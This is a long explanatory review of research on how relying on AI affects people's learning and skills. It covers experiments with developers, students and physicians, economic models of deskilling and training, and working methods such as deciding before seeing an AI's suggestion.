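The 52 participants were mostly freelance or professional developers who used the programming language Python at least once a week. None had used Trio, a Python library (a package of ready-made code) for running several operations at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two small tasks with it as quickly as they could. Half had an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4o that could write the full solution. All participants then took a quiz without AI.

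The developers who had used AI scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz than those who had not. They were not significantly faster on average, though all 26 of them finished the tasks, while four of the 26 who worked without AI ran out of time. The group without AI had higher average quiz scores at every level of experience. More than half of the participants had been coding for at least seven years.

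The quiz tested concepts, reading code and debugging, which means finding out why a program fails. The gap was largest in debugging and smallest in reading code. Shen and Tamkin had not planned this comparison, so it is weaker evidence than the overall score. A plausible reason for the pattern is that developers without AI ran into more errors during the tasks, typically three compared with one for developers with AI. Some of the errors came from misunderstanding how Trio works, so developers had to learn this to get past them.

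Reviewers of AI-written code need debugging skill most, because the code usually looks reasonable and they have to work out whether and why it would fail. The quiz tested debugging only in programs that used Trio. A developer who learned little about Trio would be a poor reviewer of AI code that uses it, but may be as good as ever at reviewing other code.

### Giving up sooner

Learners can also stop trying when the AI is gone. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) studied this in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, which reports three experiments with 1,222 American adults recruited online. In each, some participants could ask an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-5, which already had the correct answers. The sessions took 10 to 15 minutes, including the test. The assistant disappeared without warning before the last three problems, and participants could skip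 any problem without penalty.

| Task | People analysed | Solved, after AI / never had AI | Skipped, after AI / never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions, improved design | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% (not significant) |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

The first experiment's gap in solved problems is probably too large. Liu and colleagues removed anyone who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, but people with the assistant could ask it for the answers. This rule and an attention check removed 43 of the 163 people without AI and only six of the 191 with it, so the group without AI lost most of its weak solvers. In the second experiment, the researchers tested everybody before the assistant appeared and removed similar shares of both groups. The gap there was six points, down from 17 in the first.

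Skipping explains only part of the difference. In the second experiment, people who had used AI solved about 79% of the problems they attempted, compared with 83% for the others. For reading comprehension, the figures were about 83% and 90%.

Liu and colleagues offer two explanations. People who have just seen an AI finish a problem in seconds may find that doing it themselves feels slower and harder than before. They may also fail to learn how much they can do on their own, and so give up on problems they could have solved.

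A simpler possibility is that the people without AI had just practised. In the second experiment, they worked through 11 fraction problems by themselves before the test and saw the right answer after each mistake. The people who had used AI may only have needed a warm-up, like Bainbridge's plant operators, who came in early to get a feel for the process. The participants had presumably learned fractions at school, so the result fits cognitive dependence better than a failure to acquire a skill.

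Some participants may also have used AI when they were asked not to. Liu and colleagues had to trust the people without the assistant to follow this rule. In Shen and Tamkin's early trial runs on one online platform, at least a quarter of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, so the researchers switched to a platform where they could record participants' screens.

### An essay experiment with the opposite result

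Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found that AI helped students learn. They gave 211 students at Middlebury College in the United States up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write about 500 words on the topic. Some students could use any AI tool, and about two thirds of them did. The others could use the web but not AI. Supervisors watched both groups, and everyone then took a short test without help.

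Students who were not allowed AI answered 56.3% of the questions correctly, and those who were allowed it scored 6.7 percentage points higher. A week later, in a new test without AI, the students who had been allowed it were still 5.1 points ahead. Graders also rated their second essay, written without AI, higher for style and for answering the question.

Some of the immediate gain may come from cheating. Students who had been allowed AI while learning were about 13 percentage points more likely to break the rules during the test that followed. Contractor and Reyes estimate that cheating accounts for at most about a third of the immediate gain.

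The AI took over a different part of the work than it did in the Turkish classrooms. Solving problems was the skill the Turkish pupils were meant to learn, so every copied answer cost them practice. The American students were tested mainly on what they knew about a topic, and the AI could write part of the essay without taking away the reading. Students who were allowed AI spent about 12% less time on writing and 10% more on reading and searching. (They were also strong students, with an average SAT score of 1386, and those in the bottom quarter of the group gained almost nothing.)

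The result is therefore good evidence that people can learn a subject with AI, but knowing facts about gene editing doesn't mean they can find the mistake in an AI's answer about it.

Contractor and Reyes also compared their estimates with 22 others from 13 randomised experiments and found an average gain of 0.18 standard deviations. The losses often came from settings where the AI could do the practice for the learner, and the gains from settings where it acted as a coach. In an earlier study of coaching, *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* (Pardos and Bhandari, 2024), 274 people were given mathematics problems with hints written by ChatGPT, hints written by human tutors, or no hints. Only the people with ChatGPT's hints learned significantly more than those without any, though learning gains did not differ significantly between the two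 kinds of hint.

### Asking for answers and asking for explanations

How people use AI seems to matter at least as much as whether they have it. Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings of the developers and sorted those who had AI into six groups by how they used it.

| What the developer did | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked for code and nothing else | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
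| Asked a question or two, then let the AI write everything | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had the AI find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors alone | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Got the code first, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The developers who handed their debugging to the AI were the slowest and learned the least. Those who only asked about concepts ran into many errors and fixed them on their own, yet finished nearly as quickly as those who delegated everything. Retyping the AI's code instead of pasting it did not notably change quiz scores.

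The groups are very small, and the developers chose how to work. Those who asked for explanations were probably more curious and might have scored well without the AI.

Liu and colleagues' second experiment has the same problem, though with larger groups. About 61% of the people with the assistant said they had used it mainly to get answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as people who never had AI (77%). Those who said they hadn't used the assistant solved 89%. The groups did not differ significantly on the pretest, but its three easy problems are a weak measure of ability or motivation.

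Contractor and Reyes had an AI model sort the students' chat records by whether the chatbot had worked with the student or done the work for her. Students who had it do the work handed in essays that scored 0.54 standard deviations above those of students without AI, but a week later the advantage was gone. Their test scores were also no longer clearly better. Students who used it mainly to explain things kept a gain of 0.29 standard deviations on the later test, just short of statistical significance.

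Only Bastani and colleagues assigned people at random to two kinds of help. Pupils who could easily get answers did worse in the exam and pupils who got hints did not, which fits the other studies. But GPT Tutor, which gave hints, also had the correct solutions and GPT Base didn't, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from withholding answers and how much from being right. The study also tested software that refuses to give answers, so it doesn't show what happens when a teacher or manager merely advises people to ask for explanations.

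### The brain-recording study

The best-known study of learning with AI is probably *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, by Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab (2025). They had 54 people write essays while scalp electrodes recorded their brain activity. According to *PAUSE* (2026), the people who wrote with ChatGPT had the weakest connectivity between brain regions, felt the least ownership of their essays and had trouble recalling what they had written. Some effects persisted when they later wrote without it. Kosmyna and colleagues called this "cognitive debt".

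In *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) criticise the study's small sample, its analysis of the brain recordings and inconsistencies in its reported results. They also doubt that others could reproduce the analyses and say parts of the procedure aren't transparent.

Even if the brain recordings are accurate, they don't show damage. Someone who lets ChatGPT write her essay does less mental work, so her brain activity should look different. The participants' trouble recalling their essays is more relevant to learning, and it is plausible because people remember little of a text they didn't write. But the study is a preprint with 54 participants, and the trials that tested what people could do without AI are better evidence on whether they learn.

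### A lapse in effort or a lasting loss

People who do badly a minute after losing access to an AI may only need to get used to working alone again. Most of these trials didn't test people later to find out.

| Study | Test without AI | Later test |
|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues | Same 90-minute session | None reported |
| Liu and colleagues | Immediately | None |
| Shen and Tamkin | Straight after the tasks | None |
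| Contractor and Reyes | Same session | About one week later |

Some of the immediate tests are more ambiguous than others. A lapse in effort is a good explanation for the results of Liu and colleagues' participants, who earned nothing for right answers and already knew the basics. It is less convincing for the Turkish pupils, whose exams counted towards their grades. Shen and Tamkin's developers received a flat fee, but their quiz asked about a library they had never seen before that hour. Unless they studied it afterwards, they still wouldn't know the next morning what they hadn't understood by the end of the tasks.

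The week-long follow-up found a gain. Contractor and Reyes cite two other experiments with positive results, one that tested people on writing cover letters after a day and one that tested them on modifying code after a week. Liu and colleagues, however, cite a randomised trial by Barcaui (2025) in which undergraduates who had used AI for coursework retained less. These delayed tests don't settle whether AI helps or harms lasting learning in general, but they suggest that the gains and losses from a single session can last beyond it.

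Strömberg and colleagues followed learners for much longer, using 30 months of school records for 26,811 pupils in a Chinese county. In June 2025 the pupils reported when they had started using AI, after teachers told them to check the registration dates of their accounts. The researchers compared how each pupil's results changed after starting with how results changed among pupils who never started.

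Six months after pupils began using AI, their homework scores had risen by 18% and their time per assignment had fallen from 64 to 45 minutes, but their scores in monthly closed-book exams had fallen by 20%. Scores fell by 24% in high school entrance exams and by 18% in university entrance exams, though the full drop took about two years to appear.

About 81% of the AI users finished their homework faster than the fastest pupils without AI, which suggests that the AI was doing it for them. This group accounts for most of the loss. AI users who spent as long on homework as the pupils without AI lost little.

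This is the only one of these studies that shows effects building up over years, but it isn't an experiment. The comparison is valid only if users and non-users would have developed alike without AI. A pupil may start using AI for her homework because she is losing interest in school, and her marks would have fallen anyway. By the end, about 80% of pupils reported using AI, so the comparison depends on an unusual minority who never did.

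The size of the effect is another reason for caution. Monthly exam scores fell by 1.4 standard deviations, or about half that on the more common measure, which looks at each subject separately. Contractor and Reyes cite a review of 747 education trials with a median effect of 0.10. A new homework tool could lower scores far more than a typical school programme raises them, because pupils use it every day in every subject, but some of the measured effect probably comes from who chose to use it.

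The pupils were also still using AI when they took the exams, so the study doesn't show whether they would catch up if they stopped. *PAUSE* mentions a 2026 analysis with similar results, which covered 3.2 million interactions with a tutoring program over ten years. After ChatGPT came out, students spent much less time on the problems it could solve for them, and they later did worse on supervised questions.

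### What this means for people at work

Only Shen and Tamkin studied working professionals, and they studied them as beginners. Developers regularly have to learn new tools, and doctors new treatments, so the result is relevant to people with long careers. It doesn't show that these people are losing skills they already have, because the study didn't test whether the developers' existing Python skill declined.

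People at work have chances to learn that an hour-long experiment leaves out. A developer who keeps using Trio for months will have to fix failures and may catch up, particularly if she is responsible when something breaks. But she may never catch up if she asks the AI to fix each failure. The developers in the experiment who did this scored 24%.

People can also learn from working with AI, as customer-support agents did with an AI assistant in research cited by Contractor and Reyes. The agents still had to talk to customers themselves, so they kept practising the main part of their job.

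Shen and Tamkin's assistant responded only to questions, and some developers spent several minutes deciding what to ask, which may have helped them understand the task. Newer AI agents write and run the code themselves, which removes most of that time. Shen and Tamkin therefore expect agents to reduce learning further, but they didn't test one.

A new employee is in a weaker position to check the AI than an experienced one, because she may start using it before she has learned to do any part of the job without it. If she lets it do the work she was hired to learn, her output can look as good as her colleagues' for months. Her manager would have to watch her work without the AI, or ask her to explain its output, to find out whether she can check it.

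## When is losing a skill to AI a cost, and who bears it?

Using AI can leave people with less skill than they had or would have gained, but that isn't always a problem. Surgeons have already been through a similar change. Those who trained in laparoscopic surgery, which uses a camera and instruments passed through small cuts, got less practice at opening the abdomen. Tanner (2026), in *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, quotes Nabil Chehade, a surgeon who once worried that his younger colleagues wouldn't know how to fix a complication. He says that 15 or 20 years later they "don't need to open the belly", because better technology lets them handle many complications without open surgery.

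This is one surgeon's recollection, told with hindsight. In the early years, a patient with a serious complication still needed a skill that her surgeon might not have had. Losing the skill became harmless only once the technology could also be used to handle its own failures.

Margondai and colleagues cite reviews of 79 and 54 classroom studies, which found that using calculators improved pupils' calculation and problem-solving skills. They think it is an open question whether generative AI will have the same effect. One reason to doubt it is that a pupil with a calculator still has to decide which sum to do, while a chatbot can decide that for her.

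### When someone still needs the skill

Losing a skill does harm only if somebody would otherwise have used it. People who work with AI need their own skill when the system is down, when a case is unusual, and when they are the only check on the AI's answers. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) gives the example of Google, where AI generates about three quarters of new code and engineers approve it. An engineer has to step in if the code is wrong or insecure, or if the assistant is unavailable.

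A hospital can prepare for breakdowns by keeping a few experts. If one surgeon in a region can still open an abdomen, her colleagues can send her the rare patient who needs it. Keeping a few experts doesn't protect against wrong suggestions, because a reviewer who can't recognise one doesn't know which cases to send. Every reviewer may therefore need a skill that most people could safely lose if it were only a fallback.

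Reviewers may not need the whole skill, though. An engineer who checks code has to read and debug it, but may never have to write it from scratch again. But relying on AI can also weaken the skills reviewers still need. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, the developers who had used AI fell furthest behind in debugging.

### Who gains now and who pays later

An employee who delegates work to AI finishes sooner, and her employer gets more work from her. The benefit of keeping the skill to check the AI comes later, and part of it goes to other people. If she changes jobs, her next employer gets a competent reviewer without having paid for the practice. If she works in medicine and catches a cancer that the AI missed, the patient benefits most.

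The economist Gary Becker argued in 1962 that a firm in a competitive market can't recover the cost of teaching a skill that any employer can use, because it must then pay the worker what she could earn elsewhere. He concluded that trainees would pay for such training themselves by accepting lower wages while they learned. In practice, firms do pay for some general training. Acemoglu and Pischke (1999), cited by Singh and colleagues, showed that this can happen when a new skill raises a worker's wage by less than it is worth to the firm.

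Patients don't know how often their radiologist reads scans without AI, so they can't pay more for one who keeps up that skill.

Managers and workers may also value the future differently, even if nobody changes jobs. Caosun and Aral (2026) built a model of this, which *The Capability Transfer* (2026) restates. A worker who does everything herself moves towards her full potential, *S̄*. If she hands a share *u* of her work to AI, her skill settles at

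*S* = *S̄*(1 − *u*)

so delegating 40% of the work eventually leaves her with 60% of her potential. *The Capability Transfer* assumes a discount rate of 0.33 a year for a manager, who looks about three years ahead, and 0.10 for a worker. At those rates, output five years from now counts for about 19% of its value to the manager and about 61% to the worker. The manager can therefore choose a level of AI use that erodes skill, knowing that it will, and still be acting rationally.

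In a 2026 Boston Consulting Group survey, which Singh and colleagues cite, about half of business leaders said they were already seeing deskilling. Their impressions don't measure how much skill people have lost, but they make it less likely that firms neglect practice only because they haven't heard of the problem.

In the model from *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026), AI always lowers people's long-run skill because it replaces their effort. This can reduce a firm's long-run productivity, but only if skill decays fast enough.

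### How much practice a firm would choose

Singh and colleagues model a firm whose worker is less productive than its AI. The AI fails with probability *π*, and the worker then does the job alone. When the AI works, involving her lowers output, because she is slower or makes more mistakes. It also keeps up her skill, which fades if she leaves everything to the AI. Her skill stays level if the share of the work that goes through her is

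*h* = *γ*/(*φπ* + *γ*)

where *γ* is how fast skill fades and *φ* how fast she learns. With the values that the researchers use in their charts (*γ* = 0.3 and *φ* = 0.5), she has to take part in about 57% of the work if the AI fails 45% of the time. If it fails 10% of the time, the share rises to 86%, and if it fails 1% of the time, to 98%.

As the AI becomes more reliable, she therefore needs more involvement to keep her skill, but the firm has less reason to pay for it. In one chart, which uses illustrative values rather than measurements, the firm invests nothing in her skill if it expects the AI's failure rate to drop below about 10%.

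The model also leaves out a reviewer's main job, which is catching the AI's errors. In the model, the AI either works or can't be used, and whenever it works, the worker makes the result worse. A reviewer who catches errors is worth more than that worker, so her employer would have more reason to keep her in practice, though it may have trouble getting her to check the AI's work. Singh and colleagues describe a model by Bastani and Cachon (2025) in which motivating people to stay vigilant becomes so expensive as AI improves that firms may prefer a less reliable system.

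When workers can choose between two firms that pay the same, a firm may offer practice to attract them, because a job that builds skill promises higher pay later. A firm without this competition gives most practice to its least skilled workers, who are the cheapest to turn into a useful fallback, but a competing firm may favour the most skilled of those who are still less productive than the AI. If workers care little about skill when they choose a job, the chance that they will leave makes the firm offer less practice, as Becker would have predicted. Two identical firms can also end up with different policies, where one trains people and the other hires some of them afterwards.

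### Drifting into dependence

In many workplaces nobody decides how much a person should delegate, and she simply forms a habit. Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, model how such a habit develops. A person has a skill *θ* between 0 and 1 and delegates a share *p* of her tasks. The two change over time according to

*θ*′ = *θ*(1 − *θ*)·[(1 − *p*)(1 − *θ*) − *Δpθ*]

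*p*′ = *κp*(1 − *p*)·[(1 − *θ*)² − (1 − *θ*ₐ)²]

where *θ*ₐ is the AI's skill, *Δ* sets how strongly delegation erodes her skill, and *κ* how quickly she changes her habits. In the first equation, she improves through the tasks she does herself and gets worse through the ones she delegates. In the second, she delegates more if the AI's results are better than hers and less if they are worse.

If *p* never changes, her skill always ends up at the same level, wherever it started. With *Δ* = 2 and 30% delegation, that level is about 0.54. If *p* can change, she ends up either highly skilled and delegating nothing or unskilled and delegating everything, depending on where she starts. Someone exactly as good as the AI slides towards dependence if she delegates more than

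(1 − *θ*ₐ)/(1 − *θ*ₐ + *Δθ*ₐ)

of her work. With *Δ* = 2, that is a third if the AI's skill is 0.5 and only 11% if it is 0.8. A better AI therefore makes dependence more likely. An employer could prevent the slide in this model by fixing the share of work that people do themselves, although a small share would still leave them with little skill.

Huang and Vishnoi also prove that someone who starts out worse than the AI does better with it at first, but eventually does worse than she would have alone. This result depends on their assumption that a person who never uses AI eventually reaches perfect skill and so overtakes any imperfect system. If the AI were better than she could ever become, she would still lose skill by delegating, but her results wouldn't have to suffer.

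The person in the model also gets accurate feedback on her own work and the AI's, which bail judges and doctors often lack. She does each task herself or hands it to the AI, so she never reviews a suggestion. Huang and Vishnoi tried several variations, including one where she overestimates the AI and one where she learns something from its answers, and the two opposite outcomes remained. They don't claim to have calibrated the model to real people.

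In *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026) ask whether AI could weaken thinking in general. Their model separates fluid intelligence (reasoning about new problems) from crystallized intelligence (knowledge and skills gained through experience). Each affects how the other changes, and AI can strengthen or weaken these effects. If reasoning contributes less and less to building knowledge, the model can reach a point where ability no longer has a stable level. Under other conditions, ability rises and falls in cycles.

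Jolakoski and colleagues call irreversible decline in skill a modelling hypothesis and an open question. Their model shows which feedbacks could produce it, but it is too general to predict whether a radiologist will still be able to read a mammogram.

### Knowledge that people share

When people learn less, some of the harm falls on strangers. A programmer who tracks down a rare bug fixes her own system, and if she posts the answer online, she also helps many others but gets little in return. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, build a model around this difference between what the learner gains and what others gain.

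In one model, a good decision takes general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and knowledge of the case, such as a patient's symptoms. Learning provides both, but each person adds so little to general knowledge that she ignores that benefit and learns only to improve her own decisions. When an AI gives her good advice about her case, she learns less. She decides better today, but people after her inherit less general knowledge, which also goes out of date as the world changes.

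How far this goes depends on how sharply people cut back on learning when the reward for it falls. If an amount of learning *x* has an effort cost of *x*^*α*/*α*, the elasticity of effort is 1/(*α* − 1). Above an elasticity of 4, where a 10% cut in the reward reduces effort by more than a third, general knowledge can collapse to nothing, and always does if the AI is accurate enough. Below 4, accurate AI shrinks general knowledge, but any stock of it recovers to a stable level. Under a mild technical condition, people are better off in both cases with a moderately accurate AI than with a very accurate one.

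The collapse follows partly from the assumption that advice about a case is worthless without general knowledge. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) criticises another assumption, that AI can't produce general knowledge. Acemoglu and colleagues did consider a version in which AI produces some, and knowledge then falls to a low level instead of zero. A more serious objection is that nobody has measured the elasticity, because whether knowledge declines or collapses depends on it.

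*The tragedy of the cognitive commons* mentions a 25% fall in public knowledge sharing on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. The fall fits the paper's model, but programmers who ask fewer questions in public don't necessarily know less.

According to the MIT Stone Center, which published the paper, the proposed remedy is a temporary moratorium on AI agents if knowledge has fallen below the tipping point, followed by a permanent cap on their accuracy. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* describes this as politically infeasible. The cap would also be hard to set. When collapse is possible and people share knowledge very widely, the best accuracy in the model is more than 80% of the level that causes collapse, so a regulator who set the cap slightly too high could do great harm.

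### Training the next reviewers

Firms also need a reason to train beginners. A junior lawyer pays for her training by doing routine work for less than it is worth to the firm. Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem* gives the example of a firm that can charge clients $400–600 an hour for a first-year associate to review contracts. If AI reviews the contracts, she has much less to offer in return for training.

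The economists Luis Garicano and Luis Rayo examine this bargain in *Training in the Age of AI*. AI takes over basic work, which makes beginners less valuable, but it can also make experts more productive, which gives beginners more to learn. Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026) quotes Rayo calling this a "race between the two". Which effect is stronger depends on how much a fully trained person produces compared with a novice who knows just enough to do better than the AI.

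If an expert produces more than about 2.72 times as much as a novice (the exact threshold is Euler's number), training is guaranteed to be at least as profitable as it was before AI. For example, if the novice produces $100,000 a year, the expert has to produce more than about $272,000. Below the threshold there is no guarantee. Seniors have less knowledge to sell, training gets shorter, and further progress in AI could end the career path. The model assumes that trainees can't pay up front or credibly promise to pay later.

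In a model by Ide (2025), which Acemoglu and colleagues summarise, the wider economy can bear a cost when firms automate entry-level work. Long-term growth can slow because beginners no longer learn unwritten knowledge from experts.

### When practice pays for itself

A hypothetical hospital illustrates when practice is worth paying for. It uses AI to read 10,000 scans a year, and one radiologist reviews the results. At first she catches 60% of the AI's errors (the *d* of the break-even rule). If she never reads a scan without AI, this rate falls by a fifth every year, to about 25% in the fifth year. If she reads a tenth of the scans without AI, it stays at 60%. The results for those 1,000 scans are as accurate as for the others, but each scan takes an extra $20 of her time, so practice costs $20,000 a year.

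Over five years the hospital spends $100,000 on practice. In the first year it gets nothing for its money, because she hasn't lost any skill yet. In the next four years, her catch rate is 12, 22, 29 and 35 percentage points higher than it would have been, which adds up to about 98 points. If the AI's error rate is *e* and a missed error costs *L*, practice pays when

10,000 × *e* × 0.98 × *L* > $100,000

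| AI error rate | Extra errors caught in five years | Practice pays if a missed error costs more than |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 983 | $102 |
| 1% | 98 | $1,020 |
| 0.1% | 10 | $10,200 |

Practice would be worthwhile at all three rates if the errors were missed cancers, but probably at none of them if they were spelling mistakes in an address. As the AI improves, the stakes must be higher for practice to be worthwhile.

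The hospital will use a higher threshold if it doesn't bear the whole cost of an error. Suppose the AI is wrong in 1% of cases and the hospital pays a fifth of the cost of each missed error, while patients bear the rest. The hospital will then pay for practice only if a missed error costs more than about $5,100 in total. If a missed error costs between $1,020 and $5,100, practice is worthwhile for the hospital and patients combined, but not for the hospital alone. If the hospital instead bears the full cost but expects the radiologist to leave after two years, it pays $40,000 to catch 12 extra errors, and the threshold is about $3,300.

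The result depends heavily on how fast the catch rate falls. If it fell by a tenth a year instead of a fifth, the threshold at a 1% error rate would rise from $1,020 to about $1,840. The studies of endoscopists tested how well they found growths without AI, not how well they corrected its mistakes, so they don't show how fast the catch rate falls.

The example also leaves out AI breakdowns, which make practice more valuable, and cases where the radiologist wrongly overturns a correct suggestion. If practice isn't worth the money, the hospital should ask whether the radiologist's review is, because without practice the review becomes a weaker check every year.

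### What would make firms provide enough practice

Firms would provide more practice if they bore more of the cost of errors, for example through lawsuits from patients. Professional bodies can also require a minimum amount of practice, whatever employers prefer. Acemoglu and colleagues point out that rules such as minimum years of medical training keep people learning when the reward for learning falls, which makes a collapse of knowledge less likely.

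Rayo suggests other ways to pay for training. Trainees could agree to lower pay for a period afterwards, or the government could offer grants or loans, but Kellogg Insight notes that either option costs trainees or society a lot. Rayo thinks it more reasonable for universities to teach general principles so well that graduates are worth more than the AI from their first day at work. Competition for staff might also help, but in Singh and colleagues' model it can direct practice to people who are already nearly as good as the AI.

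AI developers could design assistants that encourage people to think for themselves. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) see no apparent economic incentive for developers to do so, especially if people would then use the product less. They searched the titles and abstracts of papers from leading AI conferences and found none about deskilling. A keyword search can miss papers that describe the problem in other words, and at least one developer, Anthropic, has supported research on deskilling through Shen's fellowship.

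### Does skill loss feed on itself?

People who defer to AI could practice less, lose skill, become worse at overruling it, and so defer even more. Huang and Vishnoi show that a similar cycle can develop if people behave as their model assumes. The evidence is stronger for some of these steps than for others.

People who rely on AI seem to practise less, as the eye-tracking of radiologists and the Chinese pupils' shorter homework times suggest. The Polish trainees may be an exception, because they still had to judge each case themselves.

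The evidence that less practice leaves people less skilled is strongest for learners. In experiments, pupils in Turkey and professional developers learned less when AI could do the work for them. Studies of experienced endoscopists have had mixed results, and the fall in performance seen in Poland may not have come from a lack of practice.

The evidence that losing a skill makes people worse at overruling AI is indirect. Very experienced radiologists rejected more wrong AI suggestions than beginners did, but comparing two groups doesn't show what happens when one person's skill declines. To show that, researchers would have to test how well people catch an AI's errors before and after their skill declines.

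People can also lose confidence in their own judgement without losing any skill, as the heart-sound experiment showed, and may then defer more to the AI. Margondai and colleagues cite Lee and colleagues' (2025) survey of 319 knowledge workers, in which people who had more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking. A survey can't show which came first.

Even if all four steps in the circle are real, deference doesn't have to keep growing. Suppose each step passes on 70% of the change before it. If deference rises by 10 points, the first time round the circle adds another 2.4 points (0.7⁴ ≈ 0.24), the second adds 0.6, and the total rise levels off at about 13 points. It would keep growing only if the four steps together passed on at least as much as they received. None of the studies followed the same people through all four steps.

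The Japanese endoscopists show no sign of such a spiral, since their unassisted detection didn't fall over three years. But as a group they kept doing about half of their colonoscopies without the software, which is close to the fixed share of unaided work that prevents the spiral in Huang and Vishnoi's model.

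## Which working methods keep people able to overturn a suggestion?

Keeping some of the work free of AI, as the Japanese hospital did, can preserve people's skills for the future. Other working methods protect the current decision by making a reviewer more likely to notice a wrong suggestion. A method can do one without the other, and nearly all of them take time.

### Who gives an opinion first

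A doctor who sees the AI's diagnosis before forming her own may anchor on it, meaning she starts from it and doesn't move far enough away. If she decides first, she has her own answer to compare with the AI's, and she practises diagnosis on every case.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, compared consulting an AI before and after answering, with 70 American physicians, 39 of them still in training. Each had an hour for up to six written cases based on real patients, using a version of GPT-4 instructed to act as a collaborator. One group of 27 saw the AI's analysis before giving their own. The other 43 first answered using ordinary resources such as Google and medical databases, then pasted their answers into the AI, read its analysis and could revise. In both groups the AI could also set out where the two analyses agreed and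 disagreed.

Physicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%, and those who saw it second scored 82%. The 75% score with ordinary resources is the average of the second group's answers before they saw the AI, not from a separate group. Physicians who know that help is coming may try less hard at first, which would make the AI look more useful than it was.

The three-point gap between the two orders could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6), and the researchers had designed the trial to detect a gap of ten points. For the final diagnosis and next steps, the decisions that matter most to a patient, seeing the AI first was better by 8.9 points (1.1 to 16). It was also slightly faster, at 631 seconds per case compared with 688 for deciding first. Excluding six physicians who hadn't followed the instructions raises the time for deciding first to 723 seconds, so deciding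 first took about one to one and a half minutes longer per case.

This doesn't show that deciding first is a bad idea. The AI alone scored about 87% on average, and the researchers planted no errors in its advice, so physicians usually did well to follow it. Deciding first should help most when the AI is wrong, but it didn't help doctors reject wrong suggestions about heart sounds. The better argument for deciding first is that physicians practice doing the whole diagnosis themselves, though an hour-long trial can't show whether this preserves their skill.

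Everett and colleagues also found that the AI anchors on the physician's diagnoses, even though the researchers had told it to disregard them. In a sample of 58 cases, all three of a physician's initial diagnoses appeared in the AI's list 48% of the time if the AI had already seen them and 3% of the time if it hadn't. A second opinion that repeats the first makes a doctor more confident without checking her answer. A hospital could avoid this by having the AI analyse the case before it receives her answer.

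In a related procedure, forensic examiners record what the evidence shows before they learn details that could sway them. *Forensic Science-Based Model for Identifying and Mitigating Forensic Mental Health Expert Biases* (2025) recommends a version of it for psychiatric assessments in court cases, because people who know about their biases still have them.

### Making people think first

Deciding first is one form of cognitive forcing. Doctors used other forms long before AI, such as checklists and a pause before settling on a diagnosis. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied cognitive forcing to AI suggestions in an online experiment with 199 people. Participants saw photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with one that tasted similar but had fewer. A simulated AI picked the right ingredient to remove in 75% of the meals.

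Some participants had no AI, and some saw its suggestion with an explanation straight away. The rest worked under one of three forcing designs, which made them decide before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to ask for it. The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | Suggestion with explanation | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
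| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

Forcing more than tripled the share of people who answered correctly when the AI was wrong, but people in the forcing groups still did much worse than people who never saw a suggestion. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, so this experiment gives no reason to prefer deciding first over waiting briefly.

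Across all meals, forcing made no difference to accuracy. Buçinca and colleagues also asked participants how much they enjoy effortful thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of people who chose both the right ingredient and the best replacement from 2% to 11% among those who enjoy such thinking. Among the others, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. People who liked and trusted a design more tended to do worse with it when the AI was wrong, so an employer who lets staff choose the most pleasant design may end up with a weak one.

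Later tests have been less favourable. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 participants judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three forms of forcing failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking.

*Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans in AI-Assisted Writing* (2026) tested prompts that make people question an AI's work after they have read it. Its 214 participants reviewed an AI's plan and draft for five writing tasks, and the researchers had planted an error in three of the plans. One group had to name an assumption behind a step in the plan. Another picked the most critical step and considered what would happen if it failed. A third group did both, and a fourth only clicked "Proceed".

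None of the prompts made people significantly less likely to accept a flawed plan than the button did. Naming assumptions had the best raw results, but after the researchers adjusted for differences between people and tasks, it was associated with lower accuracy than the button (odds ratio 0.45). Because the effect changed direction, it is a poor basis for choosing a prompt. The participants also hadn't tried the tasks themselves, so they had no answer of their own to compare with the AI's.

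*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) raises the more basic objection that cognitive forcing still centers on the machine's recommendation, since the explanation covers only that answer. It proposes software that helps people test hypotheses instead. Benk and Miller's participants who explored the evidence without a recommendation worked roughly this way, and took much longer without being more accurate.

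### Why an explanation can make things worse

An explanation can help a reviewer see where the AI's reasoning goes wrong only if she reads it and can recognize the error. Buçinca and colleagues argue that people rarely examine each explanation and instead form a general impression of how competent the AI is. An explanation then raises their trust whatever it contains. Benk and Miller's results fit this, because a recommendation with an explanation lowered people's demand for evidence more than a recommendation alone did.

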